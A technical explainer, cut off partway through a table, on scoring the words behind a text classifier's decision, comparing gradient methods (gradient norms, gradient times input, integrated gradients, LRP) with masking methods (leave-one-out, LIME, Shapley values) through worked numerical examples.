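# Explaining text classifiers by embedding gradients or by masking words

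## Scoring the words behind a classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sorting emails into spam and everything else. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. One common remedy is to score each word in the text by its importance to the decision. These scores are also called attributions.

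Two families of methods score the words behind a classifier's decision. Gradient methods use calculus to measure how sensitive the output is to the vector of numbers that represents each word. Masking (or perturbation) methods remove or replace words and record how the output changes. The choice of method matters because methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

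### From words to a probability

Annotators labelled this one-line film review negative: "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Suppose the classifier is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google first trained BERT on a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining). Others can turn it into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples of their own task (fine-tuning).

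A tokenizer first splits the review into tokens, the units the model takes as input. Common words stay whole, but a word missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary, as "revelatory" may well be, becomes several tokens. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the front.

Each token then gets an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In the smaller standard version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers. In *BERT* (2018), the input vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. Twelve layers then mix information between positions, so the vector at "performance" comes to depend on "revelatory" and "flat".

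After the last layer, the classifier takes the vector at the classification token and computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum is over all classes. If the review gets a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18.

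Gradient methods use the gradient of a logit with respect to a word's embedding. This gradient is a list of 768 rates, each giving how fast the logit would change if one number in the embedding increased slightly. Masking methods replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder from the model's vocabulary. BERT was pretrained partly by guessing the words hidden behind mask tokens. Fine-tuning doesn't use these tokens, so a finished classifier usually receives one again only when someone masks a word to explain a prediction.

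### One number per word

The task is to assign each word one number for one prediction and one class. The scores apply only to the text being classified, so a high score for "flat" in this review does not predict its score in a review of a film about housing, where the word may mean an apartment.

A signed score separates words that push towards the class from words that push away from it, while an unsigned score gives only the size of the influence. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their classifiers were recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. For one of these networks, "revelatory" in the review above scored −0.90, the most negative score in their list, which means the network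 did better at recognising the review as negative once the word was gone. An unsigned score would have shown "revelatory" as highly important, and a reader could easily have taken it as a reason for the negative label.

Some signed scores are in units that a reader can interpret directly, such as probability. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a newsgroup message that a classifier assigned to "atheism" with probability 0.58. The word "Posting" had a score of 0.15, so removing it should lower the probability to about 0.43.

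### Where the two families came from

Gradient scoring was adapted to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to find which pixels most influenced a network's classification. In a linear model, the weights measure this influence. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes all of them. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient, so the pixel's score is the largest of the three absolute gradients.

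A year later, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the technique to IMDB film reviews. It scored sentences as well as words, and built automatic summaries from the highest-scoring sentences. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) then computed the gradient for every dimension of every word's embedding. In all three networks tested, the largest values for "I hate the movie" were on "hate".

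Masking has roots in both fields, and the work on text came first. In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2011) sought to explain why classifiers put documents in particular classes, for uses including web advertising. In a later version, they defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. Removing six words, including "welcome", from one web page stopped the classifier from labeling it as adult content. "Welcome" seemed odd to them at first, but they recalled that such sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age.

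The image version came from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who slid a grey square across a picture and measured how the probability of the correct class changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", which was still visible in the picture. By 2016 researchers were leaving out single words in a similar way. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) defines an "omission score", the change in a network's representation of a sentence when one word is left out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's resulting predictions.

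Text is harder than images for both gradient and masking methods. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that pixels are continuous, whereas words are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word such as "flat" can't be changed slightly into another word. Gradient methods avoid this problem by working on embeddings, which can be changed by small amounts, though most of the resulting vectors correspond to no word. Masking methods use real tokens, but they must either replace the masked word with something or delete it and leave an unnatural sentence.

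### Faithfulness and plausibility

Word scores can be judged by how faithful or how plausible they are. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. Researchers usually measure plausibility more narrowly, as the overlap between the scores and human highlights, the words that annotators marked as evidence for a label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, measures it this way.

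An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without being plausible to readers, and the reverse is also possible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that for one message the classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No annotator would highlight "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so the explanation was implausible, but it described the classifier correctly. If another method had highlighted "God" and "belief" in the same message, readers would have found the explanation convincing, and it would have hidden the classifier's fault.

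Neural classifiers have similar quirks. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the model card of a film-review classifier built on a smaller relative of BERT, warns about sentences of the form "This film was filmed in" followed by a country. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Only the country differs, so a faithful explanation must attribute the gap to the country's name, though hardly any reader would regard that as evidence about the film's quality.

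A poor match with human highlights may therefore mean that the method has misdescribed the model, or that the model really is using evidence people would reject. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want no human judgement in tests of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who is given a plausible but unfaithful explanation while weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

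Even passages marked by experts need to be checked against the classifier's predictions. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) uses passages that specialists had marked in medical reports as evidence for where a cancer began. The researchers assumed the passages were plausible, but still tested whether a classifier gave the same prediction from the marked passage alone as from the full report.

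Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any set of word scores is far simpler than the network it describes, so it is always possible to find an input where the scores misrepresent the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. That seems right, and it means that a good result on film reviews may not carry over to medical notes.

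### What to fix before running a method

The scores explain a single number, called the target, and choosing a target includes choosing a class. Explaining the predicted class shows why the model answered as it did. Explaining the correct class, as Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did, shows which words helped or hindered the right answer. When the model is wrong, the two classes differ, and a word with a negative score for the correct class may have caused the mistake.

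The target can also be either the logit or the probability, and the two can give different scores. Suppose that masking "performance" in the example review lowers both logits by 1, from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.0 and −0.5. Measured on the "negative" logit, the word has a score of 1. Measured on the probability, its score is zero, since the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. For gradients and two classes, $c$ and $k$, the relation is exact:

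$$\nabla P_c = P_c\,(1 - P_c)\,\nabla (S_c - S_k)$$

The gradient of the probability is thus the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a factor that is the same for every word. In the example, the factor is about 0.15. If the classifier were 99.9% sure, the factor would be about 0.001 and every score would look tiny, but ranking the words by gradient size would still give the same order as for the logit difference.

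Researchers have not settled whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities, and most of the evidence comes from images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman preferred logits when they generated pictures typical of a class, because a picture can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), however, reports that a logit-based explanation of "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture, and that switching to probabilities can avoid this. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, partly because treating logits as the real output would require a training objective written in terms of logits. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining logits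 located the relevant image regions better, and that the choice considerably changed the results of gradient methods. A study that does not state which it used is therefore hard to compare with others.

The last choice is whether to score tokens or whole words. A gradient method scores every token, including punctuation and pieces of words, whereas human highlights cover whole words. Comparing the two requires combining the scores of a word's pieces, and the rule for combining them can change the ranking. If "revelatory" splits into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, adding them gives 0.6, which ranks the word above "flat" at 0.4. Taking the largest score (0.3) or the average (0.2) ranks it below. Masking methods can avoid this problem by hiding all the pieces of a word at once. LIME works with whole words, whatever representation the classifier uses internally.

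### When the classifier is a large language model

BERT processes the whole text at once and has a final layer built for the task. Most large language models instead predict the next token from the tokens before it. To classify a review with one, a person writes a prompt containing an instruction, the review and a request for a label, and takes the model's next word as the answer. The target is then usually the logit for the token "negative", because the model has no separate logit for the class "negative".

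In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models rate patients' risk as HIGH or LOW. The researchers added up the next-token probabilities of all the listed variants of each label word, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the HIGH total to the LOW total, known as the log-odds. Tokens with positive scores push the model towards HIGH, and those with negative scores push it towards LOW. For answers with several tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

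The instruction in the prompt is part of the input, so its words also receive scores. In "Is this review positive or negative?", the word "negative" may strongly affect the answer without being evidence about the film. The clinical study left the chat's fixed formatting text out of its displayed maps but kept it in the input and the computation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes punctuation and formatting markers from the scores. A masking method can avoid scoring the instruction by masking only the review.

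If the model writes out some reasoning before it gives the label, that reasoning becomes part of the input to the final step and may receive much of the credit that would otherwise go to the review. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) accepts such scores as an explanation of the next token, but treats the influence of the original prompt on the answer as a separate question. Someone who wants to know which words of the review mattered is asking that second question, and scores for the label token alone may not answer it.

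## Scoring words by back-propagating to their embeddings

Neural networks learn by back-propagation, which starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to find how each weight affects that error. Gradient methods use the same procedure to explain a trained classifier. They start from the target, such as the logit for "negative", instead of an error, and carry the derivatives back to the embeddings without changing the weights.

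### One gradient vector per token

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into tokens and look up each token's embedding.
2. Run the classifier forward and store what each layer computes.
3. Choose the target.
4. Run a backward pass from the target to the embeddings, which gives one gradient vector per token.
5. Reduce each vector to one number.
6. Combine the numbers of tokens that belong to the same word.

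For the backward pass, the code must give the classifier each token's embedding vector instead of its vocabulary index, and compute derivatives with respect to those vectors.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains the logit of the next token, as is usual for large language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between two logits. Its models choose between a singular and a plural verb, and explaining the difference shows which words favour one form over the other. The same target would suit a prompt that asks for "positive" or "negative".

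If the tokenizer splits the review of Michelle Williams's film into 14 tokens, the backward pass through BERT gives 14 vectors of 768 numbers, or 10,752 rates of change for nine words. Simple gradient methods give different scores mostly because they reduce these numbers to one per word in different ways.

### Reducing a vector to one number

Let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, $S$ the target, and $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} S$ the token's gradient. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

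$$\|g_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{t,j}^2}$$

The index $j$ runs over the dimensions of the embedding. This length, the L2 norm, is never negative, so the score is unsigned. The L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, is a common alternative. Some researchers instead take the mean of the entries, which keeps a sign but lets positive and negative entries cancel.

Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and is also signed:

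$$g_t \cdot x_t = \sum_j g_{t,j}\, x_{t,j}$$

Suppose a toy classifier has three-dimensional embeddings, and one token has the embedding (2, 1, 5) and the gradient (3, −4, 0).

| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16 + 0) | 5 |
| Mean | (3 − 4 + 0) / 3 | −0.33 |
| Dot product | 3·2 − 4·1 + 0·5 | 2 |

The token matters a lot by the L2 norm, is weak evidence against the class by the mean, and is evidence for the class by the dot product. All three calculations are correct, but they describe different movements of the embedding. The norm is the rate at which the target rises when the embedding moves in the most favourable direction. The mean reflects how the target changes when all three entries rise by the same amount, and the dot product reflects how it changes when the embedding grows longer without changing direction. Only the dot product depends on the embedding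 as well as the gradient. If the embedding were (1, 2, 5) and the gradient stayed the same, the dot product would be −5 and the other two scores would not change.

Real classifiers show the same disagreement. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored the words of a film review for a BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" ranked highest by the L2 norm and lowest by gradient times input. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names could have found evidence for or against it, depending on the method. The gradient can also be taken of either the logit or the probability, so Bastings and colleagues tested six variants of the plain gradient alone.

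The reduction also affects how to combine the scores of a word's pieces. Dot products are sums over dimensions, so adding those of the pieces gives the dot product for the whole word. L2 norms do not add up this way. If the gradients of two pieces have norms of 3 and 4, the gradient of the whole word, with the two vectors laid end to end, has a norm of 5, not 7. Squared L2 norms do add up (9 + 16 = 25), and so do L1 norms, so Arras and colleagues use one of these two.

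### Averaging gradients along a path

A gradient describes the classifier only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and it can be close to zero even for a word that the prediction depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method needs a reference input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, for example a zero vector in place of every embedding. It moves all the embeddings together in a straight line from the reference to the real text and averages the gradients along the way:

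$$IG_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the journey completed, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real text.

The scores add up to the difference between the target for the real text and the target for the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $h(\alpha) = S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target at a point on the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

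$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_t (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \nabla_{x_t} S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $S(x) - S(x')$. On the right, $x_t - x'_t$ does not depend on $\alpha$ and can move outside the integral, which leaves the sum of the scores:

$$S(x) - S(x') = \sum_t IG_t$$

The proof needs the target to be continuous, with a derivative at almost every point, and the usual network components meet that condition.

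If the target is $S = ab$, with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and a reference of zero for both, the inputs at fraction $\alpha$ of the path are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient there is $3\alpha$ for $a$ and $2\alpha$ for $b$, so the averages over the path are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these averages by the inputs gives each input a score of 3, and the total is 6, the value of $S$. Gradient times input would give each a score of 6 and a total of 12, twice the value of $S$.

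### Choosing the reference and the number of steps

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points, with $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$. In the example $S = ab$, 20 points give a total of 6.3 instead of 6, an error of 5%, and 100 points give 6.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually kept the error within 5%, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output and adding points if the two do not match.

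Choosing the reference is harder because no such check exists. Completeness holds for any reference, so a matching sum shows only that there were enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output itself. A two-class classifier cannot meet this condition for both classes, because its two probabilities sum to one. If the classifier assigns each class 0.5 on the reference and assigns "negative" 0.82 on the review, the scores for "negative" sum to only the difference, 0.32.

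For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used zero vectors. No word has a zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, instead used the token for unknown words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, replaced the padding token, which only fills up short inputs, with the mask token, because models such as BERT learn to handle mask tokens during pretraining. Most large language models that predict the next token have no mask token, so they can't use this method. Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the training data, a sample of training examples and, for sentences, a paraphrase.

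A token that is the same in the text and the reference always scores zero, because $x_t - x'_t$ is zero. This can be useful. In their translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the reference, so the markers scored zero. But if the reference is made of unknown-word tokens, an unknown word in the review also scores zero, however much the classifier relied on it.

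Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because of these choices. Someone explaining a real prediction does not know the right scores in advance, so they cannot use them to tune the reference. I think this is a serious objection for anyone who wants a single answer, though gradient times input avoids it only by giving up completeness.

 

### Paths through real words

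BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so its embeddings are about 30,000 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. A straight line from a zero vector or a mask token to "flat" will almost certainly pass through no other token's embedding. Halfway along, every position in the classifier's input holds a vector that belongs to no word. The classifier was never trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles language.

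Completeness holds for any smooth path from the reference to the text, not only the straight line, but the individual scores depend on the path. In the example $S = ab$, suppose the path first raises $a$ from 0 to 2 and then raises $b$ from 0 to 3. While $a$ rises, $b$ is zero and the output stays at 0, so $a$ scores 0 and $b$ scores 6. The straight line gave them 3 each. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. This is a weaker reason to use the straight line in a text classifier, where the inputs are single entries of embeddings and few readers care whether two entries are treated equally.

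*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the line with a bent path whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words. If $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_m$ are the points on the path, the score of token $t$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \nabla_{x_t} S(p_k) \cdot (p_{k+1,t} - p_{k,t})$$

The method multiplies each gradient by the step that follows it and adds up the products. The path must also be monotonic, meaning that every entry of the embedding moves from its reference value to its final value without reversing direction. An embedding has hundreds of entries, and hardly any real word lies between the two ends on all of them, so the points lie near words rather than exactly on them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line, searches for real words near each point, and then enforces the same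 monotonic condition.

Both kinds of path change all the words together, so even a point with a real word at every position may not be a real sentence. Enguehard objects that the sentences in between may have no clear meaning, or a very different one from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore changes one word at a time. To score "flat", it keeps the rest of the review fixed and moves the embedding at that position from the mask token's embedding to that of "flat". It then does the same for the next word.

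Completeness has a surprising consequence here. The reference for "flat" is the review with "flat" masked, and no other embedding moves, so the whole difference in output goes to "flat":

$$\sum_j SIG_{t,j} = S(x) - S(x \text{ with token } t \text{ masked})$$

The right side is the leave-one-out score, which a masking method gets by hiding the word and running the classifier again. A sequential score summed over the embedding's dimensions is therefore a leave-one-out score, apart from approximation error and any later rescaling. The gradients along the path add only a breakdown by dimension, which the sum discards. Because each word has its own reference, the words' scores also no longer add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full review and for one fully masked reference.

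### When layer normalisation cancels the score

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and most large language models, repeatedly rescale their vectors with a step called layer normalisation. It usually subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by the entries' standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. For example, the vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1) before the learned scale and shift. Doubling the vector to (2, 6) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is still (−1, 1).

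Now suppose layer normalisation directly follows the input vectors, and no other route leads from them to the output. Multiplying $x_t$ by any positive number $c$ then leaves the target unchanged. Its derivative with respect to $c$ must be zero, and by the chain rule that derivative at $c = 1$ is gradient times input:

$$0 = \frac{d}{dc} S(c\,x_t)\Big|_{c=1} = g_t \cdot x_t$$

Every token gets a score of zero, no matter how much the prediction depends on it.

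In practice the result is not exactly zero, because programmers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the total score is multiplied by $\epsilon / (\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ as it passes back through the normalisation. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about one millionth of the score remains.

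BERT comes close to this case, but with an important difference. What it normalises is the sum of the token, position and segment vectors. Write $e_t$ for the token's own embedding and $p_t$ for the other two vectors combined. The proof applies to the sum, so $g_t \cdot (e_t + p_t) = 0$ apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. Because the vectors are simply added, the gradient is the same for each of them, and therefore

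$$g_t \cdot e_t = -\,g_t \cdot p_t$$

Gradient times input for the token's own embedding is therefore generally nonzero, and it equals the negative of the score for its position and segment. If $e_t$ is (2, 1, 3), $p_t$ is (−1, 1, 3) and the gradient is (−4, 5, −1), the token scores −6 and the other vectors score 6. Anyone who runs the method on BERT has to say which vector counts as the input, because using the sum would make every score zero.

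The plain mean of the gradient is a worse score. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to every entry of the vector does not change the output. The entries of the gradient must therefore sum to zero, and in BERT this is also true for the token's own embedding. Any differences between tokens in the mean gradient are rounding error. The gradient norm has neither problem.

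Integrated gradients can give inaccurate scores if the path shrinks the whole sum of token embeddings and position vectors towards zero. The output then stays almost constant along nearly the entire path and changes only right next to the reference, where even 1,000 evenly spaced steps may miss the change. Moving only the token embeddings avoids this.

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama normalise the vector inside each layer, and a residual connection carries the original vector around the normalisation. Rescaling the vector changes how much it contributes compared with the rest of the layer, so the proof does not apply to these models.

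### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Ali and colleagues' remedy belongs to a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first developed for images. LRP treats the target as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, and the total should stay the same from layer to layer. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its embedding.

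For a layer that computes weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule is to divide relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a value of 2 and a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the scores from becoming extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The constant $b_j$, called the bias, receives a share of the relevance, so the word scores usually do not add up exactly to the target.

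For weighted sums, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, apart from $\epsilon$. The two methods differ at the nonlinear activation functions, where LRP passes each unit's relevance back unchanged, while an ordinary backward pass multiplies the gradient by the function's slope. DeepLIFT, a related method, back-propagates differences in activation from a reference, so information can pass even where the gradient is zero. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considered DeepLIFT alongside the sequential and discretized variants.

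Transformers need extra rules because of attention, the step that mixes information between positions. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors called values. To get the weights, it multiplies vectors called queries and keys and applies a softmax to the results. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Both steps then become weighted sums, and the relevance no longer vanishes at the normalisation. In code, this means marking these quantities as constants and running gradient times input as usual, which does not change the classifier's prediction.

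Fixing the attention weights has a cost. A word can affect the prediction by drawing attention towards or away from other words, and this method gives it no credit for doing so. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance back through the weights as well. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half the relevance. For the product of 2 and 3, that means 3 each, the same as integrated gradients with a zero reference. At the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

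$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. It does not preserve total relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not. Even when all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ positions gives each a weight of $1/N$, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. The normalisation step passes relevance back unchanged.

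Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP can also run as a modified form of gradient times input. To halve the relevance passing through a product, the program splits the product into two equal halves and marks one as a constant. The halves still add up to the full product in the forward pass, but only one has a gradient.

The same halving rule makes the scores depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which then get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the other numbers get 6 each. The function and its gradient are the same in both cases, but the scores for 2 and 4 have swapped. Integrated gradients from zero would give each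 number 8 in either case.

You and colleagues also found this effect in a small trained network whose attention had no softmax. In standard attention, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so a programmer cannot regroup them the same way, and the evidence that the problem matters there is weaker. You and colleagues separately object to the softmax rule because, when the inputs to a softmax are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal and the local slope is a poor predictor of what would happen if a word were removed. In their tests on BERT, Ali and colleagues' simpler rule agreed better with leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP did.

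## Scoring words by masking them

Masking methods use no derivatives, so a user needs only the ability to run the classifier many times, not access to its weights.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest masking method hides one word, runs the classifier again and subtracts. If $S$ is the target and $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text with word $t$ hidden, the leave-one-out score is

$$LOO_t = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus t})$$

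A text of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ runs, one for the full text and one for each word.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "dull lifeless film", and the target is the probability of "negative". This table gives invented values of that probability for every combination of visible words.

| Visible words | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.86 |
| lifeless | 0.80 |
| film | 0.44 |
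| dull lifeless | 0.95 |
| dull film | 0.84 |
| lifeless film | 0.78 |
| dull lifeless film | 0.94 |

Hiding "dull" lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.78, so "dull" scores 0.16. "Lifeless" scores 0.94 − 0.84 = 0.10, and "film" scores 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01. These scores add up to 0.25, although the three words together raise the probability by 0.44. Either adjective is nearly enough to make the review negative, so when one is hidden, the other keeps the probability high.

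When the scores are changes in class probability, a word's scores sum to zero across the classes. "Dull" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.16, so it must lower that of "positive" by the same amount. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, propose this as a requirement for all explanations, because a word that counted in favour of every class would explain nothing.

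### LIME

Leave-one-out never hides "dull" and "lifeless" together, so it can't reveal that they overlap. LIME hides random sets of words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what its standard code does with a text that has $d$ distinct words:

1. Draw a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, all equally likely. Pick $s$ distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them.
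2. Run the classifier on what remains and record the probability $y$ of the class.
3. Repeat both steps many times (5,000 samples by default).
4. Give each shortened text a weight that falls as the number of deleted words rises.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from the presence or absence of each word. Its coefficients are the word scores.

The weight of sample $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s_i/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

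The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, controls how fast the weight falls as words are deleted. A text missing a quarter of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.87, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing three quarters gets 0.14. The weight depends only on the number of distinct words deleted, so a text missing only "the" and a text missing only "dull" count as equally close to the original.

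Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if word $j$ remains in sample $i$ and 0 if it does not. The linear fit chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The last term penalizes large coefficients. With the default $\lambda = 1$ and 5,000 samples, it has little effect. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words. They choose these with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the model using only those words.

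For "dull lifeless film", the weights are 0.76 for texts missing one word, 0.24 for texts missing two and 0.0003 for the empty text. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the fitted linear model has a constant term of 0.543 and scores of 0.253 for "dull", 0.193 for "lifeless" and 0.024 for "film". The score for "film" is positive even though adding "film" lowers the probability in every case in the table. This error arises because "dull" and "lifeless" together raise the probability by much less than the sum of their separate effects. A linear model can't represent this, so some of the mismatch ends up in the score for "film". The linear model predicts 0.57 for "film" alone, but the classifier outputs 0.44. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user, which would give some warning of such errors.

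Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, and that these values make sense for simple classifiers. If the classifier is linear, for example, a word's score is close to the classifier's coefficient for that word multiplied by the word's weighted frequency in the text. But they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2.

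Deleting every occurrence of a word also gives all its uses a single score. If a review calls the acting "good" and the script "not good", LIME in this form can't score the two uses of "good" separately.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text classifier, the players are the words and the payoff is the output. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $v(A)$ the output when only the words in $A$ are visible. The Shapley value of word $t$ is

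$$\phi_t = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{t\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The square bracket holds the effect of adding the word to the set $A$. The fraction is the share of all possible word orders in which exactly the words in $A$ come before $t$. The same value therefore comes from revealing the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each word makes when it appears. Three words have six orders:

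| Order of appearance | dull | lifeless | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, lifeless, film | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| dull, film, lifeless | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
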